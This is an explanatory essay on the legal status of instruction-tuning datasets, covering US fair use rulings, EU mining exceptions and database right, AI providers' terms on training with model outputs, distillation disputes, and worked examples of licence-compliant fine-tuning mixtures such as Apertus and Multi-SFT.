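In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California ruled that training generative models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which led to the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, Judge Alsup called the training highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, mainly because they had produced no real evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing works. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

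*Bartz* ended in a settlement, so no appeals court will review Alsup's fair use reasoning in that case. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026). The payment is for piracy, not for training on lawfully acquired text.

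Jewitt and colleagues cite *Kadrey* and the trial court's 2025 decision in *Ross* as examples of how unpredictable fair use is. The outcomes differ, but the facts do too, since chatbots serve a different purpose from the novels in *Kadrey*, whereas Ross served the same purpose as Westlaw.

The book cases also support Mahari and colleagues' argument, though less obviously. Authors had claimed that Anthropic and Meta deprived them of fees for licensing books as training data, and both judges rejected the claim. Chhabria considered it circular, because a rights holder can always say that an unpaid user should have paid. The trial judge in *Ross*, however, counted harm to a potential market for legal training data, as Carlton Fields noted in *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The circularity objection is much weaker for a dataset made for training, because its main market,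 if it has one at all, is licensing to model developers.

#### Replies to the argument

Some legal scholars dispute that training needs a licence even when the purposes are close. In *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, Tushnet (2025) announced a brief, written with four other law professors, that argued in *Ross* that training is fair use. The panel decided otherwise, at least for a direct competitor.

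Creators can have a financial interest in how a free dataset is used. One who publishes under a non-commercial licence, for example, may also sell commercial licences. In 2008 a US appeals court recognised, in a dispute over free software for model railways, that people who give their work away on conditions can have an economic interest in those conditions. A developer could argue that nobody loses a sale because most public instruction datasets are free. That is fair for datasets with permissive licences, but their users don't need fair use anyway. The dispute is about users who break a condition or have no licence.

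A better reply is that many instruction datasets contain text that was not written for training. People who typed questions into ChatGPT and shared the conversations on ShareGPT wanted help or amusement. The exam questions and film reviews in Flan were also written for other purposes. The original argument is strongest for datasets that people wrote by hand for training, such as Dolly and OpenAssistant, and weak for chat logs.

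Mahari and colleagues are probably right that a company has a weaker fair use defence for purpose-written data than for scraped books, but no court in these three cases ruled on purpose-written data. The practical risk may be lower than the weaker defence suggests. Under US law, the creators of an American work must register it before they can sue, and they generally cannot claim fixed statutory damages for infringement that began before registration. Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw, but academics probably rarely register the datasets they upload.

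### European exceptions and the database right

The EU has no general fair use defence, but its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders can't opt out. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material on the public internet, the reservation should be machine-readable, but lawyers still disagree about what counts as machine-readable.

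The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs, which suggests legislators thought training could fall under the exception. But in November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised.

Neither exception depends on whether a use is transformative, so it matters less in the EU that a dataset was made for training. It could still matter, because under the directive the exceptions must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation, and the normal exploitation of a training dataset is training. A creator who sells such a dataset could argue that Article 4 doesn't allow companies to take it for free.

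The exceptions permit copying and extraction but not publication. A company that lawfully mines a dataset in France still needs permission to upload a cleaned version for others.

EU law also has a separate right in databases, created by a 1996 directive. For 15 years, it lets a database's maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents, provided the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating the contents does not count. Paying annotators to write 15,000 answers would therefore not qualify, but paying them to check 15,000 existing answers might.

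The database right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Databricks, an American company, would not ordinarily have it in Dolly. The claim is stronger for OpenAssistant, because the German non-profit LAION organised it and volunteers spent much of their time reviewing one another's messages. The mining exceptions also apply to the database right. Anyone who goes beyond them should check whether the licence covers this right. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences does, but MIT and Apache 2.0 do not mention it.

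It can be hard to tell which country's law applies. Mahari and colleagues note that annotators, developers and users may all be in different places, and that the applicable law may depend on where each step happened. A developer who plans to release a model worldwide does best to satisfy the strictest rule at each step.

### Whether a model is an adaptation of its data

Mahari and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model is an adaptation of its training data (in US terms, a derivative work). If it is, releasing the model means releasing a version of the data, and share-alike conditions would apply. If it is not, most licence conditions do not extend beyond training.

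The case for treating a model as an adaptation is that the training data changes its weights, which can sometimes reproduce parts of that data. But a translation or a film version contains recognisable expression from the original, and a model's weights usually do not. The answer may well depend on memorisation. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, which users could retrieve with simple prompts. In the same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model which did not store its training pictures was not an infringing copy of them. The rulings concern copies, not adaptations, but they suggest that a model carries more legal risk if it can reproduce its training examples.

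Fine-tuning often passes over the same examples two or three times, which makes it easier for a model to memorise some of them. A developer can check for this before release by sending the model a sample of requests from the dataset and looking for long passages in its output that are identical to the recorded responses.

The definitions in the licences don't settle the question. The Creative Commons licences define adapted material as something based on the original and modified in a way that requires permission under copyright law, so the answer still depends on that law. Under Apache 2.0, the changes in a derivative work must amount to an original work of authorship, and weights calculated by a program may not meet that test.

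Li trained a private version of the medical model on all the trial reports and a public version on only the 1,431 permissively licensed ones, because Li could find no settled answer on whether developers may openly release weights trained on the rest. The public model scored 0.925 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the possible answers, and the private one scored 0.940. The two models also read inputs of different lengths, so the licence restriction may not explain the whole gap, but Li found that the same training set-up did worse on the smaller set.

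This careful separation still had gaps. The public model came with word counts from all 2,657 reports. Li kept these counts so that the same rule would shorten the reports for both this model and Gemma 4, a larger model in the comparison. The public model also started from the weights of an earlier model whose training texts Li had not checked one by one.

### What the conditions require

Creative Commons says its licences apply only where someone needs permission. The version 4.0 licences state that people do not have to follow the conditions if an exception such as fair use covers what they do. On this view, a European company that trains on a CC BY-NC dataset under Article 4 would not breach the licence. Creative Commons has also said that attaching one of its licences does not by itself opt a work out of mining, though a court might disagree.

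If permission is needed, the licence conditions start to apply at different points. Attribution is required when someone shares the material, so a developer who trains privately on CC BY data and releases nothing does not have to credit anyone. Someone who republishes the data must name the creator, link to the licence, keep any copyright notice and indicate changes. For a released model, credit is required only if the model contains or adapts the data. Giving credit anyway takes little effort, because the licences allow any reasonable form, such as a page with links to each dataset. Mahari and colleagues observe that developers commonly cite only a collection, which often does not meet a condition to credit the particular dataset.

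Neglecting a notice can lead to the loss of a licence. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Court of Milan ruling that a company lost its software licence retroactively because it ignored the conditions, which made its commercial distribution an infringement. Under Creative Commons' 4.0 licences, permission ends automatically with a breach but returns if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

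The share-alike condition also applies only when someone shares an adaptation. A company may therefore train on CC BY-SA data and keep the model private. If it releases the model, and the model is an adaptation, it must use the same or a compatible licence, which would rule out ordinary proprietary terms. It is clearer when a dataset is an adaptation. Someone who translates Dolly into Polish and publishes the result has made one and must keep the share-alike licence.

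The non-commercial condition applies earlier than the others, because under a CC BY-NC licence even copying is allowed only for non-commercial purposes. The licence defines these as purposes not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. A company that trains its product on such data exceeds what the licence permits as soon as training begins, whether or not the model counts as an adaptation. Creative Commons' guidance applies the condition at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the trained model.

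Suppose a university trains a model on CC BY-NC data for research and publishes the weights, and a company then uses the model in a product. The university complied with the licence. The company never copied the data, so if the model is not an adaptation of the data, it is hard to see which of the dataset creators' rights the company has infringed. Creative Commons' guidance suggests otherwise, and a company that wants certainty should ask the creators for a commercial licence.

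### Datasets without a licence

Mahari and colleagues advise that developers can often treat unlicensed datasets as open to commercial use, which fits poorly with their argument about fair use. If training on purpose-made data usually needs permission, a dataset whose creators never gave any should be among the riskiest to use. The default rule Jewitt and colleagues apply is the better starting point.

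US courts sometimes infer a licence from a person's conduct, and a researcher who uploads a file titled "instruction-tuning data" plainly expects people to train on it. Such an implied licence is narrow, though. It might cover academic experiments but not a commercial product, and a creator who received nothing in return can usually withdraw it. GitHub's terms of service let other users view and copy a public repository within GitHub, but they don't give general permission to train on it elsewhere.

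In the EU, Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it unless the rights holder has objected. A dataset with no licence and no opt-out may therefore be easier to train on in the EU than in the US, but publishing a copy requires permission in both.

A developer who can't reach the creators should therefore decide separately whether to train on the data and whether to republish it. Training a private research model on the data carries a modest risk that some organisations will accept. Republishing the records is much harder to justify, and others can get the same data from a link to the original and a script that downloads and processes it, so the developer doesn't need to distribute a copy.

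The table assumes that whoever attached the licence had the right to do so. "Settled" means that the licence text or basic copyright law gives a clear answer, and "disputed" means that the answer depends on one of the open questions above.

| Licence | Training a model | Releasing the model | Redistributing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed. Disputed: whether the data's notices must accompany it | Settled: allowed with the licence text and notices |
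| Attribution (CC BY) | Settled: allowed | Settled: allowed. Disputed: whether credit is compulsory | Settled: allowed with credit and a note of changes |
| Share-alike (CC BY-SA) | Settled: allowed | Disputed: whether the model must carry the same licence | Settled: allowed with credit; adapted versions need the same or a compatible licence |
| Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) | Settled: allowed for non-commercial purposes. Disputed: whether a company can rely on fair use or Article 4 instead | Disputed: whether the condition follows the model into commercial products | Settled: allowed with credit, for non-commercial purposes only |
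| No-derivatives (CC BY-ND) | Settled: allowed | Disputed: forbidden if the model is an adaptation | Settled: unaltered copies only, with credit |
| Behavioural restrictions (OpenRAIL, AI2 ImpACT) | Settled: allowed outside the prohibited uses | Disputed: how far the restrictions bind users of the model | Settled: allowed if the restrictions go with the data |
| No licence | Disputed: depends on fair use or an implied licence in the US, and on Article 4 in the EU | Disputed: depends on whether training was lawful and whether the model contains the data | Settled: needs the creators' permission unless an exception applies |

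## Handling responses written by commercial models

A dataset can carry an MIT or Apache 2.0 label even though a commercial chatbot wrote every response in it. The label covers only what the uploader permits, and whoever generated the text is still bound by the contract they accepted with the model's provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid their customers to use the output to build competing models. A reuser therefore needs to find out which model wrote the responses and whether its provider's terms can bind a person who only downloaded a file.

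### How common the problem is

In the Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit, OpenAI's terms made up about 12% of the licences recorded, and 45.5% of the restrictively licensed datasets were synthetic. Neither figure measures how many datasets commercial models wrote, because the first leaves out datasets whose creators never mentioned OpenAI's terms and the second includes text from open models as well.

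*Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer count, made while building a commercially usable collection in five European languages. It considered 59 datasets, excluding mathematics and coding, and rejected 45 (76%) over licensing or provenance. It treated any mention of a commercial model in a dataset's card, code repository or paper as evidence of a provenance problem. The 76% includes ordinary licence problems and comes from a small, hand-picked list, but the provenance check would have missed any dataset whose creator used GPT-4 without disclosing it.

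The same team compared the fine-tuning data of five open model projects. Only NVIDIA's Nemotron had taken all its synthetic data from permissively licensed or open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Apertus, EuroLLM, OLMo and Salamandra had not, although openness is much of their appeal. Baiamonte and colleagues made a licensing mistake of their own by listing their 89,982 examples from Flan as Apache 2.0, a licence that Google gave only to the code.

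### What the providers forbid

OpenAI has separate contracts for businesses and consumers. The business contract is the Services Agreement. OpenAI issued a May 2025 version of it, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still named it as a governing agreement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover people in Europe who use ChatGPT as individuals. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to its business customers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) set specific rules for developers, in addition to the general terms for all users of its services (Google, 2026).

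| Terms | What the user may not do | Rights in the output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI, apart from two exceptions | The customer owns it |
| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | Use output to develop competing models, or extract output automatically | The user owns it |
| Anthropic, business | Access the service to train competing models without approval, or support someone else's attempt | The customer owns it, if the customer obeys the terms |
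| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop competing models | Google does not claim it |
| Google, general | Use AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine learning models | Google does not claim it |

OpenAI's two exceptions let business customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models and train tools that classify or organise data, if they do not share those tools. A developer could therefore train a private toxicity filter on labels generated by GPT but could not publish it.

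None of the contracts defines "compete". Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives the fullest explanation. Customers may train tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation or search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. Instruction datasets exist mainly to train chatbots, so the ban covers them. The page is also inconsistent, because it prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", yet the obvious way to build the permitted sentiment tool is to have Claude label reviews and train a smaller model to reproduce the labels.

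These restrictions also cover requests that GPT-4 wrote or translated and its judgements of which of two answers was better, since these are outputs too. A preference dataset can pair human requests with responses from open-weight models and still depend on a commercial model for its rankings. Google also forbids developers to train any model on answers that Gemini builds from live search results.

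### Changes over time

Whoever generated the text accepted the terms in force at the time, so the date of generation matters. In March 2023, OpenAI's terms simply barred customers from using output to develop competing models (OpenAI, 2023). By August, its business terms included the exceptions for private classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models (OpenAI, 2023), and the 2025 version keeps them.

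Google's generative AI terms of March 2023 forbade customers to use the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", and did not limit the ban to competing models. The May 2024 and 2026 editions of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* covered only competing models. But Google's general terms of July 2026, including the UK edition, again contain the broad ban. Google gives the API terms priority if the two conflict, so a developer can argue that the narrower ban applies. Google could reply that there is no conflict, because a developer can obey both.

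Anthropic had the same ban on training competitors in an earlier version of its commercial terms, and has since added wording about resale.

The biggest changes have come from open-weight models. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using their output to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. Meta began to allow this with Llama 3.1, in July 2024, but anyone who distributes a model trained on the output must put "Llama" at the start of its name and display "Built with Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025 and expressly permitted distillation, meaning training on another model's output. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS are licensed under Apache 2.0. A provenance record therefore needs the exact model version, because "written by Llama" or "written by an OpenAI model" is too vague to show which terms apply.

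### Who owns the output

In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in a response that a model wrote unaided. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. British law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author.

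Even where copyright in model output exists, the providers have mostly assigned it to their customers. OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in the output. Anthropic does so only "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms, so it could argue that a customer who used the output to train a competing model never received the rights. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic could enforce its copyright against people who never agreed to its terms, but only in a country that recognises copyright in the text.

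A response can also contain someone else's protected work. OpenAI warns that code from its models may be subject to third-party licences. It promises, with several exceptions, to cover its API customers if a third party sues them over output. That promise does not extend to people who download the same output in a dataset.

### Whom the terms bind

#### The publisher

Without copyright, a provider has to rely mainly on its contract with the person who generated the text. Whether publishing a dataset breaches that contract depends on the wording. OpenAI's business customers may not use output to *develop* competing models. Stanford developed a model from the Alpaca data, but a breach is harder to show when someone only uploads a file of GPT responses, because they haven't developed a model.

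Publishing Claude or Gemini output looks riskier. Anthropic forbids customers from helping third parties attempt the restricted conduct, and its help page applies this rule to training on outputs. Google holds API customers responsible for how recipients use the generated content they share. A publisher who labels a file of Gemini responses "instruction-tuning data" shows that they intend it for training.

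The damages a provider could recover may be small. OpenAI's business contract allows it to claim lost profits when a customer breaks the usage restrictions, but caps the total at what the customer paid over the previous year. Stanford spent less than $500 on generating the Alpaca data, so a claim capped at a similar amount would hardly be worth bringing. The cap does not cover grossly negligent or wilful misconduct, which might include reading the ban and ignoring it. Anthropic's contract has a similar cap, excludes lost profits and makes no exception for training competing models. Both companies can also ask for a court order or suspend the account, and suspension would probably do the most harm to a business that runs its products on one of these models.

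#### The downloader

A contract ordinarily binds only those who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD had sold telephone listings on discs, with terms in the box that prohibited commercial use. A US appeals court enforced those terms against a buyer, even though copyright did not protect the listings, but observed that the terms would not bind someone who found a disc in the street. Someone who finds GPT responses on Hugging Face is in much the same position.

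Many downloaders have an account with the provider and have agreed to its terms, but those terms may not restrict training on responses generated for someone else. In OpenAI's business contract, "Output" means responses to the customer's own input, and responses generated for others are "not considered Customer's Output". A customer who trains on somebody else's GPT responses therefore does not seem to break that clause. Anthropic restricts *accessing the service* to train a competitor, and downloading a file from another website does not require accessing Claude.

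Google's general terms are the broadest. They cover AI-generated content from Google's services regardless of who asked for it, and Google treats anyone who uses those services, signed in or not, as having agreed. Read literally, the terms bar anyone who uses Google Search from training any model on a downloaded set of Gemini responses. A court seems very unlikely to go that far, because the clause appears in a list of ways to abuse Google's services, and US courts usually want evidence that people had notice of the terms and accepted them.

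The position changes if the publisher makes people promise to follow OpenAI's terms before they download the dataset, because anyone who clicks "agree" has made that promise to the publisher.

#### Claims outside contract

Providers have a few other possible claims, but none fits an ordinary downloader well. Interference with contract requires someone to knowingly cause a breach. A company that hires people to collect ChatGPT responses for a rival model could be liable, but a student who finds the file two years later did not cause the breach. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and anyone can read a public dataset. Anthropic even classifies output as the customer's confidential information, not its own. Computer misuse laws cover unauthorised access to machines, so they could apply to someone who opened false accounts to gather the text, but not to someone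 who downloads it from a hosting site.

### Whether the restrictions are enforceable

Anthropic gives both a commercial and a safety reason for banning customers from training rival models on Claude's output. Customers who do this are using Anthropic's investment to compete with it. The new model may also lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot monitor how people use it.

The commercial reason is stronger than the safety reason. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and copying its behaviour from a few million answers is cheap by comparison. *ProCD* gives the commercial reason some legal support, because the court accepted that a company may use a contract to protect an expensive collection of uncopyrighted facts. The safety reason does not fit the rules well. Anthropic lets customers train non-competing tools without asking how safe they are, but forbids them to train a competing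 chatbot without its approval, however careful the developer is.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley made the critics' case in a 2024 paper on AI terms of use. They argued that model weights and outputs largely fall outside copyright, so providers may have nothing to license. In their view, a provider that uses a contract to control copying of uncopyrighted text is creating something close to a private copyright, which federal law may override. They thought restrictions on competition were even less likely to be enforceable than restrictions on harmful uses.

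Some courts have accepted similar arguments. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions, holding that federal copyright law displaced the claim. In 2024 a trial judge in California reached a similar result in a suit by the social network X against the data company Bright Data for scraping its users' posts. These rulings are difficult to reconcile with *ProCD*, and a judge could distinguish them from a case about a paying API customer who expressly promised not to train competing models.

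Critics can also argue from California law, which both OpenAI and Anthropic choose to govern their contracts with US business customers. A state statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business. In 2020, however, the state's Supreme Court held that judges must weigh the actual effect on competition when the restraint is between businesses. A court might well see little harm to competition if a customer had to use an open-weight model to generate data, now that several good ones exist.

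Critics also complain that the providers trained their own models on text from people who never agreed to it. This is a fair moral objection, but it would not normally release a customer from terms they had accepted. On balance, a provider has a respectable case against a customer who systematically generated training data for a rival, but a poor one against somebody who downloaded a public file.

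### What providers and governments have done

Enforcement so far has concentrated on large-scale collection, mainly by Chinese companies. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In April 2025 a US House committee on competition with China concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership and gave distillation as one of its reasons.

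The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it was improving its detection and sharing technical indicators with other AI companies. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract output through disguised routes. In April, the White House's science office accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In the same memo, the office promised to share information with the companies and look for ways to hold the groups accountable.

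All of this concerns people who queried the models themselves, often under false identities. No provider appears to have sued anyone merely for training on a public dataset, and copies of Alpaca and ShareGPT have remained on Hugging Face for years. That history is reassuring for people who download these datasets, but the absence of lawsuits does not give them permission, and the political climate has become much less tolerant since 2023. Datasets that someone collected through fraudulent accounts and then published are probably the most likely to attract attention.

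### A worked example: the Rufus-Air recipe

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), from a team at Amazon, gives an unusually clear record of this problem. It describes how the team trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. For supervised fine-tuning, they combined 17 public datasets into about nine million examples without changing the responses. An appendix lists the terms stated on each dataset's page, alongside the models or sources its contents came from.

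The dataset pages list the Apache 2.0 licence for seven of the datasets, CC BY 4.0 for six and MIT for three. The remaining one is for research only. Chang and colleagues add that the provenance information "does not supersede the dataset-page terms". This is sensible, because a permissive licence on the model that wrote a dataset does not lift restrictions set by the dataset's publisher. But the statement leaves open whether a permissive label is enough when a commercial model wrote the text.

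The table shows how two readers who want to train a commercial model might treat five of the datasets. The cautious reader wants both the stated terms and the provenance to be clear, while the tolerant reader relies on the stated terms.

| Dataset | Stated terms | Recorded provenance | Cautious reader | Tolerant reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior-Reasoning-SFT | CC BY 4.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | Uses it with credit | Uses it with credit |
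| hermes_reasoning_tool_use | Apache 2.0 | ShareGPT conversations | Leaves it out unless the record proves wrong | Uses it |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Research only | AM-Thinking-v1, an Apache 2.0 model | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Scale-SWE-Distilled | CC BY 4.0 | GitHub pull requests; no model named | Finds out which model wrote the responses | Uses it with credit |
| ToolMind | Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek and Mixtral models, drawing on five older datasets | Traces the five older datasets | Uses it |

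The two readers agree about GPT-OSS, because OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0 and its API terms do not govern copies that people run themselves. Searching a provenance record for "OpenAI" or "GPT" would wrongly flag the dataset for its GPT-OSS responses.

They also agree about AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, whose publishers prohibit commercial use. A company that used it commercially anyway would be knowingly going against those terms, relying on the untested theory that machine-written responses have no copyright and the restriction therefore has no force. Amazon's researchers included the dataset in a published experiment, which may count as research, but a company repeating the recipe for a product could not use that defence.

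The cautious and tolerant readers disagree most about the ShareGPT entry. ChatGPT wrote the responses on that site. The cautious reader objects that OpenAI's users had promised not to use this text for competing models, and that whoever applied the Apache label may not have owned the requests either. The tolerant reader replies that a downloader made no such promise about other people's conversations. Both should first check the provenance entry, which may be a misunderstanding: "ShareGPT" is also the name of a common file format for conversations, and it would be odd to derive a dataset about reasoning and tool use from ordinary chats of 2023.

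For five of the 17 datasets, the appendix doesn't name a model that wrote the responses. One of these is Scale-SWE-Distilled, although the word "Distilled" strongly suggests that a model was involved. The appendix also covers only fine-tuning, the first of eight training stages. Some later stages used AI judges to score responses, so anyone checking the whole recipe would also need the terms for those judges.

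How much caution is worthwhile depends on who is reusing the data. A hobbyist with no OpenAI account risks little by keeping the ShareGPT-derived dataset. A company that depends on OpenAI's API, or expects a buyer's lawyers to inspect its training data, has good reason to leave the dataset out or replace its responses with ones from an open-weight model.

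## Building a mixture that respects its licences

A single non-commercial dataset can restrict a whole mixture, so a developer needs to apply one policy to every component and record the result for each. Teams trying to build compliant mixtures have made different choices about what to exclude. The Apertus team, which developed a family of Swiss language models, excluded share-alike data but at first kept responses from OpenAI's models. The Multi-SFT team rejected such responses but kept some share-alike data.

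### The procedure

1. Write the policy down before choosing datasets. It should cover non-commercial and share-alike licences, missing licences, and responses from closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service. A developer who decides case by case will be tempted to make exceptions for the datasets that raise test scores most.
2. Classify every component, using the results of the licence trace. For a collection, classify each dataset inside it.
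3. Exclude whatever fails, or replace it. Some creators will agree to a commercial licence, and an open-weight model can write new responses to existing requests.
4. Attach the licence to each record, along with the source dataset and its version, the credit line, and the name of any model that wrote the text. Do this before merging the files, because afterwards it is hard to tell where a record came from.
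5. Measure the loss by training on the mixture with and without the excluded data.

Share-alike licences are the hardest to set a policy on, because they allow commercial use but their conditions may also apply to the finished model. It is legally uncertain how these conditions carry over from training data to a model's output, according to the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*. A company that plans to release the weights under its own terms can avoid the question by leaving out share-alike data.

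A licence policy can also have several tiers. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) sorted the sources of a pretraining dataset (text for the first stage of training) into three. One tier holds public-domain text and text with explicit open licences, another holds code from repositories that earlier curators had screened, and the last holds government works, which often have no explicit licence. A developer who becomes more cautious can then drop a whole tier.

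Nguyen and colleagues accepted synthetic data only if both the model that generated it and its source material were permissively licensed. The rule is sound but hard to follow. Their own sources include UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that relies on ratings from GPT-4. They also counted "CC-BY-SA" as a permissive keyword when searching for web pages, so a policy should define "permissive".

### A worked example

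Suppose a developer wants to sell a model and has found four datasets with 175,000 records in total. The table shows what remains as the policy becomes stricter.

| Component | Commercial use allowed by label | Closed-model responses also excluded | Share-alike also excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Apache 2.0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| CC BY-NC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT, with closed-model responses | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
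| CC BY-SA | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Total | 155,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 |

The rule on closed models removes by far the most records, almost two thirds of those that the labels allow. Whether to apply it depends on how much weight the developer gives the providers' terms, which may not bind someone who only downloads a file. A developer who worries about share-alike conditions but not about those terms would keep 140,000 records.

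Replacing the responses can recover much of the lost data. If people wrote the 100,000 requests in the MIT dataset and agreed to that licence, the developer can have an open-weight model answer them again. The strictest policy then leaves 140,000 records instead of 40,000. New responses would not make the CC BY-NC dataset available for commercial use, because its requests are under the non-commercial licence too. The developer has to ask its creators for permission.

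The number of records a policy excludes is only a rough guide to its effect on the model. If the 20,000 non-commercial records were the only ones with long conversations, excluding them could hurt the model more than excluding a larger set of short questions.

### How the Apertus team filters its data

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project, which released version 1.0 of its language models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) required all fine-tuning and preference data to have a licence permitting both redistribution and commercial use, and a documented, reproducible collection method. They therefore excluded datasets with non-commercial, share-alike, ambiguous or missing licences. They also excluded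 sources whose owners had opted out of AI training through robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers.

The team checked that each collection's licence agreed with the licences of all the datasets inside it. It excluded material that someone had relicensed without the right to do so, and described such cases as rare. That is surprising, because in the 2023 audit about a quarter of the commercial-use labels on Hugging Face contradicted the creators' terms. Perhaps the team had already picked unusually well-documented collections, or perhaps it relied on labels that were wrong.

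A program then removed the failing records, using separate rules for each dataset, and kept a log. In swiss-ai's *Post-Training Data Processing Pipeline*, the project's published code, licence filtering is a separate step after conversion to a single format and before decontamination, which removes questions that also appear in the evaluation tests. This makes it possible to measure the effect of licence filtering by itself.

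Another cleaning step removed records containing names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", so that Apertus would not misstate who made it. This is sensible, but a response that begins by naming OpenAI is also good evidence that a closed model wrote it, so anyone copying the method should check provenance before removing these records.

The team placed version 1.5 on the European market in July 2026. Their new technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), describes how they kept the same exclusions and extended them to images and audio. For composite medical and satellite-image collections, they approved individual sources or records rather than relying on the collection's licence. They also publish a spreadsheet of dataset versions and licences, which they treat as the authoritative record of their decisions.

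Outsiders need that kind of detail to check whether a team followed its policy. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the licence of People's Speech, a large set of recordings, as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", although the policy excludes share-alike data. The team may have used only the CC BY part, but the summary states this restriction only for two other compound datasets.

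### Does Apertus fail on provenance?

Baiamonte and colleagues' comparison of open model projects passed Apertus on its dataset licences but failed it on provenance, because closed models had generated some of its synthetic data.

For version 1.0, this is correct. Its fine-tuning mixture of about 4.2 million examples included 298,556 from WildChat, whose responses came from OpenAI's models. Another 125,522 were maths problems that GPT-4o had written for Tülu 3, a 2024 successor to the Tülu models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report replacing any of this text, but they had not promised to exclude it, since their policy was about dataset licences. The fail reflects the stricter standard that Baiamonte and colleagues apply on this point, and is not evidence that the Swiss team broke a contract. Under the 1.0 policy, the developer in the worked example would keep 140,000 records.

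The criticism looks largely out of date for version 1.5. Baiamonte and colleagues cited the 2025 report, and the newer mixture of 3,707,851 text examples no longer lists WildChat or the Tülu 3 maths problems. But Xu and colleagues don't name the model behind every dataset they kept, so anyone reusing the mixture who wants to meet the Multi-SFT standard would still have to check sources such as Medical-o1 and Glaive's function-calling data.

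Multi-SFT would fail the Apertus policy because two of its 13 datasets, a translated version of Dolly and a set of questions about supplied documents, have share-alike licences. Together they contribute 41,238 of its 502,818 pairs, or 8%. Baiamonte and colleagues label both correctly, and both allow commercial use, so including them follows the team's own rule. But the share-alike terms make "permissively licensed", the description in the paper's title, too generous.

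Flan, which is mislabelled as Apache 2.0, is a more serious problem because it makes up another 18% of the pairs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed Flan from their preference prompts because they considered its licence non-permissive. A cautious reuser can drop these three datasets from Multi-SFT and still have 371,598 pairs.

### Regenerating responses with open models

To regenerate a record, a developer deletes the closed model's response, gives the request to an open-weight model and saves the new answer. The developer should leave the old response out of the new model's input, because a paraphrase or translation of it would still be based on the closed model's text.

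Baiamonte and colleagues rejected 45 of their 59 candidate datasets. If a dataset had a permissive licence and only part of it came from a closed model, they regenerated that part instead of rejecting the dataset. They used Mistral Small and two Qwen models to produce text in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

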